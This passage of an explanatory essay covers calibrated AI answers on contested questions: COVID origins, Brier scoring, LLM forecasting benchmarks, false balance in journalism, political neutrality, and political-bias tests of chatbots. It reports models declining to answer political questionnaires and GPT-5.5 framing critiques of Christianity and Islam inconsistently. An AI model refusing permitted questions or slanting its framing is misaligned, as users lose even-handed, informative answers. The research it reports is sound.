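Scientists and intelligence agencies have studied where the pandemic began for almost seven years without settling it. The main possibilities are that the virus passed naturally from an animal to a person, perhaps at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, and that it escaped through an accident at a laboratory in the same city. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* describes how American agencies divide:

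| Agency | Leaning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural origin | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |

Confidence here means how good the evidence is, which is separate from how likely the conclusion is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 70% estimate based on one blurred photograph. For example, the CIA now thinks a laboratory origin is more likely, but AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025) notes that the change did not result from new intelligence. A chatbot that reports "the CIA concluded it was a lab leak" leaves out how confident the agency is in that judgment.

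Scientists lean toward a natural origin for COVID-19. In early 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other researchers from 47 countries. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence supported a natural origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information the group had asked for.

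The evidence explains some of this division. Many of the first known patients lived near the market, and swabs from stalls that sold wild animals contained genetic material from both the virus and the animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, which the authorities quickly closed and cleaned. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related bat viruses. In 2018 it took part in a grant proposal to give such viruses a feature that the pandemic virus also has, but the American funder rejected the proposal. Nobody has shown that the institute had the virus or a close enough ancestor.

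The dispute has since become more political but not much clearer. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the departing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records and accused Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert during the pandemic, of interfering. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found that the records show him attending meetings and suggesting experts, but not steering an assessment. The records include a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* emphasises its finding that the conditions for an accidental release existed in Wuhan. IBTimes UK reports that the same assessment gave equal weight to a natural origin.

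Five agencies favour a natural origin and three favour a laboratory, but this count is weak evidence because the agencies share much of their intelligence and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The agencies may be biased too, because they answer to politicians. The scientists' survey partly fails Miller's diversity condition, since virologists have a professional interest in not finding their field responsible for a pandemic. Even so, a natural origin looks more likely than a laboratory accident, and a model could reasonably give it a probability of 60 to 80%. The model should say that this figure is a judgement and name the missing evidence that would change it. Someone who gives more weight to the grant proposal could defend 50%. Near-certainty in either direction goes beyond anything the scientists or the agencies have published.

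### How to score a probability

Figures like these are useful only if they match the model's actual estimates, so developers need a scoring method that rewards honest odds. The most common is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines the score for one question as (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

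Suppose that a bill has a 70% chance of passing. The table shows what different forecasts would cost.

| Stated probability | Cost if the bill passes | Cost if it fails | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. In this example, a forecaster who says 95% does worse than one who says 50%, even though the event is more likely than not.

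Other scoring rules that look fair encourage exaggeration. One such rule sets the penalty as the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty under this rule would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A model trained this way would learn to sound certain about everything that was more likely than not. Developers create much the same incentive when they grade only whether a verdict is right or wrong.

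Good calibration isn't enough by itself. If sitting members of a legislature win 90% of their races, a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of them a 90% chance, but those odds don't show which seats are more likely to change hands. A model gets a better Brier score if it can also tell the safe seats from the doubtful ones.

### How well models forecast politics

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected experts' predictions over the next two decades and found that, on average, they did little better than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. His later tournaments identified a small group of people who did consistently well, whom he called superforecasters. Subject specialists don't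 seem to have a large advantage over superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

AI models have caught up quickly. The same institute runs ForecastBench, a test on events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026 the leading AI systems had probably drawn level, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a contest run by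 the forecasting website Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Humans still took the top four individual places.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where humans and bots competed in the same season. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the current market price. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. When someone asks a chatbot who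 will win an election and an active market exists, the market price may be about as good as any forecast the model could make itself.

The top systems in these rankings are mostly specialised ones that search for news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Calibration may also lag behind accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (December 2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions and concluded that they were particularly weak at judging their own uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

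Models' skill on policy questions is harder to judge, because the headline scores combine elections and wars with share prices and economic statistics, and a model can be strong on one and weak on another. Policy questions also tend to be conditional. A voter wants to know what will happen to jobs if the government raises a tariff, compared with if it doesn't. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still need to test. They are difficult to test because the government either raises the tariff or doesn't, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

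### Claims that never resolve

Researchers may never establish the origin of COVID-19. If they don't, they can't use a Brier score to judge whether 70% was a good answer, but they can still check it indirectly.

A first check on a model's probabilities is whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a natural origin of COVID-19 a 70% chance when asked about animals, and a laboratory accident a 45% chance when asked about laboratories. If it bet at those odds, it would pay $1.15 for two tickets, of which at most one could pay out $1, so it would lose at least 15 cents whatever the truth. Asking about the same claim in several ways, including from both political sides, exposes errors of this kind. Passing this check doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, because a model that always gives 99% and 1% would also pass.

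Similar cases with known answers are more informative. The Soviet government blamed a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat, but later evidence showed that the bacteria had leaked from a military laboratory. The SARS virus of 2003 came from animals. A researcher could give a model only the evidence available at the time of each outbreak and score the odds it gives. But current models have already learned the answers from their training data, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites work showing that models fail when told to act as if they lacked such knowledge. The test would need obscure cases, or a model trained only on text from before the answers were known.

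A model can also forecast discoveries that bear on the question. It might give the chance that by 2030 scientists will find a virus in wild animals close enough to the Covid-19 virus to be its direct ancestor, or that a government will release laboratory records from late 2019. These forecasts can be checked, and a model that does badly on them has probably misjudged the state of the evidence. But such discoveries can take a long time. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, researchers needed more than a decade to find a cave in southern China where the bats carried all the genetic components of the SARS virus.

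## Should a model state the best-supported conclusion or present both sides?

When a model finds that the evidence favours one answer, it can state that answer or describe the rival views and leave the user to judge. Journalists have faced the same choice for about a century. They have usually chosen balance, quoting a credible person from each side and giving both roughly equal attention.

### Balance in science news

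Presenting both sides suits many political stories, in which two parties want different things and it isn't the reporter's job to choose between them. It also saves time, because a reporter on a deadline can quote two scientists without finding out which one is right.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how presenting both sides affected news about global warming. They found 3,543 news stories in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, and read a sample of 636. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation explained all of it. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and another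 6% presented only the view that humans were contributing. Most stories in 1988 and 1989 had stressed the human role. Equal treatment became usual in 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources.

The Boykoffs' standard is too strict for the early years. In 1990 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, thought natural variability might explain most of the observed warming. It first reported a "discernible" human influence in its second assessment, in 1995. A story that gave both views equal attention was therefore a fair account of the science in 1990, though no longer in 2002.

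The Boykoffs also counted stories about what to do about climate change, and found that 78% gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, mandatory ones. They treated this as the same failure, because they thought scientists agreed that governments must act. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, objected that this confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. The objection is right, because whether to cut emissions by law depends partly on who should bear the cost, and climatologists have no special authority on that. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), pointed to surveys in which most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. The Boykoffs counted articles and did not measure what readers believed.

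In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, published a review of the broadcaster's science coverage that found a similar problem. The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote the review, thought most of the coverage was good, but found that programme-makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. Ellerton (2014) reported in *The problem of false balance when reporting on science* that the BBC trained staff in response. The Trust also told programme-makers to find out where scientists agreed and make that clear to audiences.

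The habit of presenting both sides continued after the training. Terzian (2025) recounts in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* that BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate in 2018 on "Is climate change real?" The Green Party campaigner Rupert Read refused to appear opposite a climate change denier, so the station found a replacement for him and went ahead. About a month later, the BBC's director of news told staff in writing that they did not need a denier to balance the debate.

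News organisations sometimes present both sides of a dispute even when their own staff have established which is right. During the 2019 British election, the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's fact-checkers had found that this was untrue, but its main television news left out the finding and set the claim against a rebuttal from Labour. Researchers who studied the coverage suspected that editors feared looking biased on their most prominent programme.

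### What audiences infer from a disagreement

A listener who hears two guests on a respected programme disagree has some reason to think the question is open. Terzian argues that this inference can be rational. The broadcaster's invitation is evidence that a guest is credible, and a listener without scientific training may have nothing better to go on. The broadcaster can foresee this, so it carries most of the blame if the listener is misled.

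Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether giving people exact figures prevents the mistake. In one experiment, 393 American adults learned how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. Two had strong support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed, and 2% disagreed, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. The panel was divided on the other two. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

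The comments made people see less agreement where the economists largely agreed, and changed little where they were split. On the strongly supported statements, readers of the comments were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effect was small, explaining roughly 3% of the variation in people's ratings of agreement, but everyone had the true percentages on the same screen. In Koehler's experiments with film reviews, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations when participants could skim the quoted reviews and about 0.6 when they had to rate each one. Ordinary readers, who tend to remember a quotation better than a percentage, may be affected more than these participants were.

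In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp (2021), reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimate of how much experts agree, even when a mainstream argument accompanied it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. The drop disappeared when participants then read a statement about where the weight of evidence lay. In the two experiments of *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, about 90% of participants accepted that humans are changing the climate, yet sceptical claims seemed truer to them after a single repetition.

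Correcting people's beliefs about what experts think may not change their political views, though. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites a 2017 study in which messages about the scientific consensus had no effect on support for climate policies, and another in which they did not change beliefs about climate change. A chatbot should report a consensus because it is true and relevant, whether or not this persuades anyone.

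### Two remedies and a criticism

In 2005 Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, proposed weight-of-evidence reporting. Reporters still quote more than one view, but they also find out which view most of the evidence and experts support, and tell the audience. This is less demanding than deciding for themselves what is true.

Wikipedia's rule of due weight requires editors to cover the significant views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many members of the public hold them. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss the idea that it is flat, but a separate article describes that belief and plainly calls it false. The rule makes Wikipedia slow to recognise a minority view that is correct. For example, an encyclopedia that followed it in the 1920s would have given Wegener's theory of continental drift only a short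 paragraph.

Giving the stronger side more voices may not be enough. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, nearly all of them students in Germany, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Watching the denier made participants less willing to get vaccinated, and having five scientists face one denier instead of three facing three did not reliably help. A short text beforehand that explained false balance reduced the denier's effect. A direct rebuttal of the denier's claims reduced it more, at least in the two larger experiments.

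These experiments used articles, tables and videos, so they are indirect evidence about chatbots. They still suggest that an answer about a lopsided dispute should begin with the conclusion and, if it mentions the dissenting claim, explain what is wrong with it. Two matching paragraphs followed by "most scientists favour the first view" would repeat the arrangement that misled Koehler's participants.

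Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, makes a broader criticism of the "view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In a 2010 essay he described journalists who place themselves between two parties and offer that position as a reason to trust them. Being in the middle defends them against charges of bias but doesn't make their reports accurate, and the middle moves whenever one party does. Rosen would rather journalists disclose their perspectives and earn trust by showing their reporting. A chatbot that claims to have no political views is open to the same criticism, since people chose its training examples and instructions.

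### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject, that the centre is itself a political position, and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. Models learn from slanted text and from people with opinions, and because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, a model could be neutral on average and still favour one side in a particular conversation.

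These points count against some kinds of neutrality more than others. A model doesn't have to recommend centrist policies, because it can decline to recommend any. The point about silence concerns neutrality of effect, which the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished from neutrality of aim. For example, a chatbot that tells everyone who asks how to register to vote will help a party that has more unregistered supporters, even though the developer didn't intend this. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible and thought it futile to pursue. Neutrality of aim is more realistic, but outsiders can't observe a developer's aims, so in practice they have to check whether the model treats similar requests alike.

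Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality rather than concluding that developers should give up on it. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

| Level | Approximation | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse | Adds no slanted content | Leaves the user uninformed |
| One answer | Give related facts without answering | Offers some information | Can confuse, or hint at a view |
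| One answer | Present all reasonable views | Covers the range of opinion | Long, and open to false balance |
| One answer | Give a slanted answer and label it | Warns the user | The slant can still persuade |
| One system | Answer every user alike | Consistent | Little personal help |
| One system | Mirror each user's own leaning | Fits what the user wants | Reinforces existing views |
| One system | Publish the system's leanings | Helps users choose a system | Leaves the leanings in place |
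| All systems | Offer many models with different leanings | Gives users a choice | Contradictory answers, some of them unsafe |

The list is useful, but some of its items conflict. A system can't give everyone the same answer to a question and also mirror each user's leaning on it. To choose between them, a developer needs to know what neutrality is for, and people have quite different views on that.

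### Four positions

One position is that a model should state a conclusion wherever the evidence supports one. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs to hear "no". A survey of opinions would leave the parent to weigh evidence that the model can assess better. A consistent supporter might extend this to morality, since a model that lists "reasons on both sides" of slavery misrepresents the state of the moral argument. Fisher and colleagues take a similar view of human rights. They tested models released in 2024 and early 2025 on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 69% of the questions. Few moral disputes are as one-sided as slavery, however. On carbon taxes, a model can cite evidence for its forecast of emissions, but it has no comparable evidence for how much people today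 should sacrifice for people in 2100.

The second position is to be neutral on values but not on facts. Its best support comes from Rawls. His *Political Liberalism* (1993) argues that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about how to live, because they weigh considerations differently and have had different experiences, so a state should not base its fundamental laws on one contested view of the good life. Although nobody has to obey a chatbot as they must obey a state, the unelected company behind it still has reason not to tell millions of citizens what to want. This restraint doesn't extend to facts, since Rawls allowed public argument to draw on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial".

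This position also leads to sensible judgements about the climate coverage. By 2002, newspapers were wrong to treat the cause of the warming as evenly disputed, but they had good reason to report several views on how to respond to it. The position's weakness is that facts and values do not always separate cleanly, as the word "cruel" showed, and that the choice of facts can itself favour one side.

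Others think the model should present every serious view and let the user judge. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic reasons in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear it defended will hold the correct view without understanding the grounds for it. In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, similarly describes its goal on politically disputed topics as helping users explore several perspectives instead of offering a single answer.

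Mill's argument against silencing people supports presenting both sides less than it may seem to, because a model that calls a claim false has not silenced anyone. He also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and said that in mathematics all the argument is on one side. He feared losing the understanding that comes from answering an opponent, and wanted teachers to find a substitute for it. A chatbot can supply one by stating the conclusion and then, when a user asks, making the strongest case against it. Presenting both sides also requires judgement, because someone has to decide which views are serious.

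The last option is to offer openly partisan models and let people choose, as newspapers have long done. Rosen's criticism lends this some support, because a declared leaning is easier to allow for than a hidden one. No single company would have to be fair to everyone, either. Fisher and colleagues include a version of this option, defined by how much models' answers to the same question vary. That is a poor measure for factual questions, since adding a model that denies global warming would raise the score. Competition also corrects errors only if people compare sources. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views, so many would probably choose a chatbot that agrees with them and seldom consult another.

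The second position seems the best default of the four. A model that follows it can still treat a few moral questions, such as slavery, as closed, as in the first position, and can explain the opposing case on request, as in the third. Partisan models can exist alongside this default as long as people who want a fair summary can still get one.

### What changes when the speaker is a chatbot

Newspapers and encyclopedias are imperfect guides here, because chatbots differ from them in ways that might call for more restraint or for plainer speech.

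The most obvious difference is reach. Suppose a chatbot advises 10 million voters and its opinions change one vote in 200, always in the same direction. That moves 50,000 votes. Joe Biden's Electoral College majority in 2020 depended on leads in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin that totalled about 43,000 votes. The chatbot's users would have to live in the right states to decide such an election, but even a slight influence on millions of people is a reason for restraint on questions of value. On questions of fact, wide reach makes every kind of error more serious, including vagueness. A model that wrongly calls a settled question open misinforms as many people as one that wrongly calls an open question settled. Reach is therefore a reason to match confidence to the evidence more carefully, not to hedge everything.

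A chatbot can also adapt its answer to the person asking, as ChatGPT does with its memory feature. This is a reason to state factual conclusions plainly and keep them the same for everyone, though the model can still vary its examples and vocabulary. On questions of values, the right approach depends on who raises the subject. Helping a voter who has stated a goal, as Claude did with the Los Angeles ballot, respects the voter's judgement. An unrequested opinion phrased to suit what the model knows about the user could be much more manipulative than a newspaper editorial, so it is better for the model to hold back.

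Chatbot users also rarely know who wrote the model's instructions. By contrast, regular readers of The Wall Street Journal know that its opinion pages are conservative, and Wikipedia's readers can look up the arguments behind an article. This is a good reason for a model not to volunteer political opinions, but evasive answers can hide editorial choices too. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's known leanings and their likely sources. The label would help, though they cite evidence that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias.

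Finally, a company may profit from blandness. Developers want customers in every party and sell to governments, so an answer that offends nobody is commercially safe even when it is uninformative. Such answers may also lose little approval. Stray and colleagues found that approval of balanced answers on divisive issues was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the participant's own side. This argument favours stating conclusions plainly, because it gives reason for suspicion when a developer treats a well-supported factual conclusion as a matter of perspective. It doesn't show that restraint is wrong, since a company can have a selfish motive for a good policy. Some companies might instead profit from flattering one political camp, in which case confident partisan answers deserve the same suspicion.

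### Who decides that a question is closed

The four positions disagree less about ordinary questions than their slogans suggest. Nearly everyone would want a model to say when the polls close, and few would want it to volunteer a favourite candidate. The positions differ on whether moral questions can ever be settled, and on how much directness is worth giving up to keep both sides' trust. Stray and colleagues compare neutrality to the role of a mediator, who is useful only while both parties will talk to them. A blunt answer about the 2020 election may drive away the people who most need it, so a model has reason to phrase the answer tactfully, but not to change its substance.

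The deepest disagreement is over who may declare a factual question settled. Even the rule "be neutral on values but not on facts" depends on the answer, because Rawls's exception covers only science that is "not controversial". He could have meant controversial among scientists or among citizens.

If a model treats a question as open whenever people publicly disagree about it, anyone with money can keep it open by funding disagreement. In 1998 a newspaper obtained a draft plan by American oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit scientists who doubted that climate change was a serious risk. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the groups planned to measure their success partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If the plan had worked, a model that counted such articles to decide whether scientists were divided would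 have overstated the division.

Leaving the decision to experts also has risks. Facebook's reversal on the origin of Covid-19 and the World Health Organization's mistake about airborne spread show that institutions can treat a question as settled too early. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which the Boykoffs had named as an industry lobby group, exaggerated when it accused them in *Journalistic Balancing Act?* of making a case for censorship. A newspaper can decline to give a claim equal space while its supporters publish it elsewhere.

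Developers have the practical power to decide, but they are poorly suited to decide alone because they can change an answer overnight without telling anyone. Letting the model decide may work better as models improve at weighing evidence, though users who think it is wrong have nobody to appeal to. Requiring approval from both political sides would let either side block statements of fact.

Wikipedia offers a more promising precedent. In 2017 its editors decided, after a public discussion, that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable as a source. Anyone can read the arguments and ask to reopen the matter. A developer could similarly publish its standard for calling a question settled. For each of its most disputed decisions, it could also publish the date, the evidence, and the findings that would change the decision. Outsiders could then check whether it holds both political sides to the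 same standard.

A model can also reduce the harm from a wrong decision by giving the evidence for its conclusion and addressing the main rival explanation. An answer about global warming such as "The evidence strongly supports a human cause. The main rival explanation is the sun, but its output has not risen since the 1950s while temperatures have" gives a sceptical reader something to check. If the model has treated a question as settled too early, a reader can find the mistake more easily in this kind of answer than in a bare "yes" or in two balanced paragraphs, one for each side.

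## Do political tests measure anything real in a language model?

To check whether chatbots treat both political sides alike, researchers at first used questionnaires written for people. The most popular was the Political Compass, a website that has offered much the same 62 statements since 2001, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site turns their choices into two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. To test a model, researchers put each statement in a prompt, told the model to pick an option, and scored the answers as if a person had given them.

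Opinion surveys have no built-in scale, so researchers compared models' answers with those of real groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They took the questions from Pew polls or from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Most of this early work placed chatbots left of centre.

### The spinning arrow

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) how much such results depended on the procedure. They tested ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral.

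Of 12 earlier studies that used the Compass, ten forced models to choose an option. Without that pressure, GPT-4 gave no usable answers, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave them only 76% of the time. In a sample of the unusable answers, 95% stressed that an AI has no opinions and 63% gave arguments for both sides. When given stronger instructions, such as "or I will lose my job", GPT-4 still mostly declined and the Llama 2 models stopped complying. If a model takes sides only under such pressure, the side it takes is weak evidence about its ordinary answers.

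Small changes of wording also affected the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's 2020 chart. Across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, but its scores always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, as did Mistral's.

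In the last experiment, the models had to write free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This suggests that some of the multiple-choice score came from a tendency to agree with whatever statement was in the prompt.

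### Newer models, and a defence of the questionnaires

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Compass to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of wording, layout and language for each. They also worked out the site's scoring formula by submitting hundreds of random answer sheets. A model that ignores the statements and always picks "strongly disagree" scores 0 on economics and 4.4 towards authoritarian. A model that answers at random scores, on average, in the exact centre, so a centrist score can mean that the model is too weak to take the test.

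The smallest Gemma model's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction 50% of the time, the rate expected from random answers. For the largest model, the figure was about 70% on both scales, averaged over all those variations. When the researchers told the largest model to answer as a centrist, its answers to economic statements became milder but pointed left almost as often. The share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell from 71% to 64%.

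A change in a model's score after an update is poor evidence that the developer changed the model's politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on politically neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, moved models' scores in much the same way as training on political text. Opinion surveys have a similar problem. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites a finding that models' answers can become statistically random after researchers correct for the order of the options.

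Some researchers defend the questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) points to earlier work in which different questionnaires placed models on the same side. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) keeps the survey approach but replaces the poorly documented Political Compass with the World Values Survey, varies the prompts, and also checks free text. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores, while phrasing explained under 2%. The share explained by the choice of model depends on how much the tested models differ, but it supports comparisons between them. Questionnaires can therefore show which way a model leans, and sometimes how models rank, more reliably than they can show a model's exact position.

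It is less clear whether the direction predicts anything else. Barmettler asked 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and the models agreed most with left-wing parties. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's short summaries. In these votes they agreed most with the centre and centre-right. A model's Smartvote position did not predict its votes, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. GPT-5.4 also matched the public's verdict on 47 of the 48 referendums, all held between 2021 and 2026, so it may have remembered some of the results.

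Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would have no defensible neutral point. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that "political bias" means distance from neutrality, so the term has no clear meaning until someone defines neutrality. The midpoint of the Political Compass merely reflects a website's scoring formula, and a country's average opinion is not neutral either.

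### Paired prompts

One way around this is to compare a model's answers with each other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness (whether both were similarly deep, engaged and well supported), opposing perspectives (whether they included counterarguments and caveats) and refusals.

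Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Opus acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, and Llama refused most often, in 9%. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect this difference.

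To check the grader, the company had GPT-5 mark a sample of the same answers. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% between human graders in a similar evaluation. Much of that 92% could be due to chance. If each grader passed 90% of pairs, about the average score here, they would agree on 82% even if they picked those pairs at random (0.9² + 0.1²). High agreement also can't reveal problems that both graders miss.

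A more basic limit is that none of the criteria measures accuracy, so two essays full of invented statistics can pass as easily as two accurate ones. Looking for equally strong evidence on both sides can even penalise honesty. If one request asked for research showing that vaccines cause autism and the paired request asked for research showing that they don't, a truthful model should fail, because the evidence is not equally strong.

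In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same pairs on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test, but both the model version and the grader had changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the model.

They also wrote their own pairs, such as socialism and capitalism, to catch slanted framing in answers that look equally helpful. GPT-5.5 scored 76% for helpfulness but 38% for consistent framing. When asked to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and attributed the harms to particular laws, movements and interpretations. This method catches bias that even-handedness scores miss, but it works only if the two subjects deserve similar treatment.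 Socialism and capitalism have different histories, so accurate accounts of them may differ in tone.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angry conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five axes:

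| Axis | What lowers the grade |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance with scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political language |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side when the user didn't ask for one side |
| Political refusals | Declining to answer without a good reason |

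The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The older models' worst scores were already low, at 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% cut lowers them by 0.03 to 0.04. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero either. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative ones.

The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of all answers were political, for example, almost 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The test also left out web search, which often supplies the facts in answers about current politics.

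### When firms grade themselves

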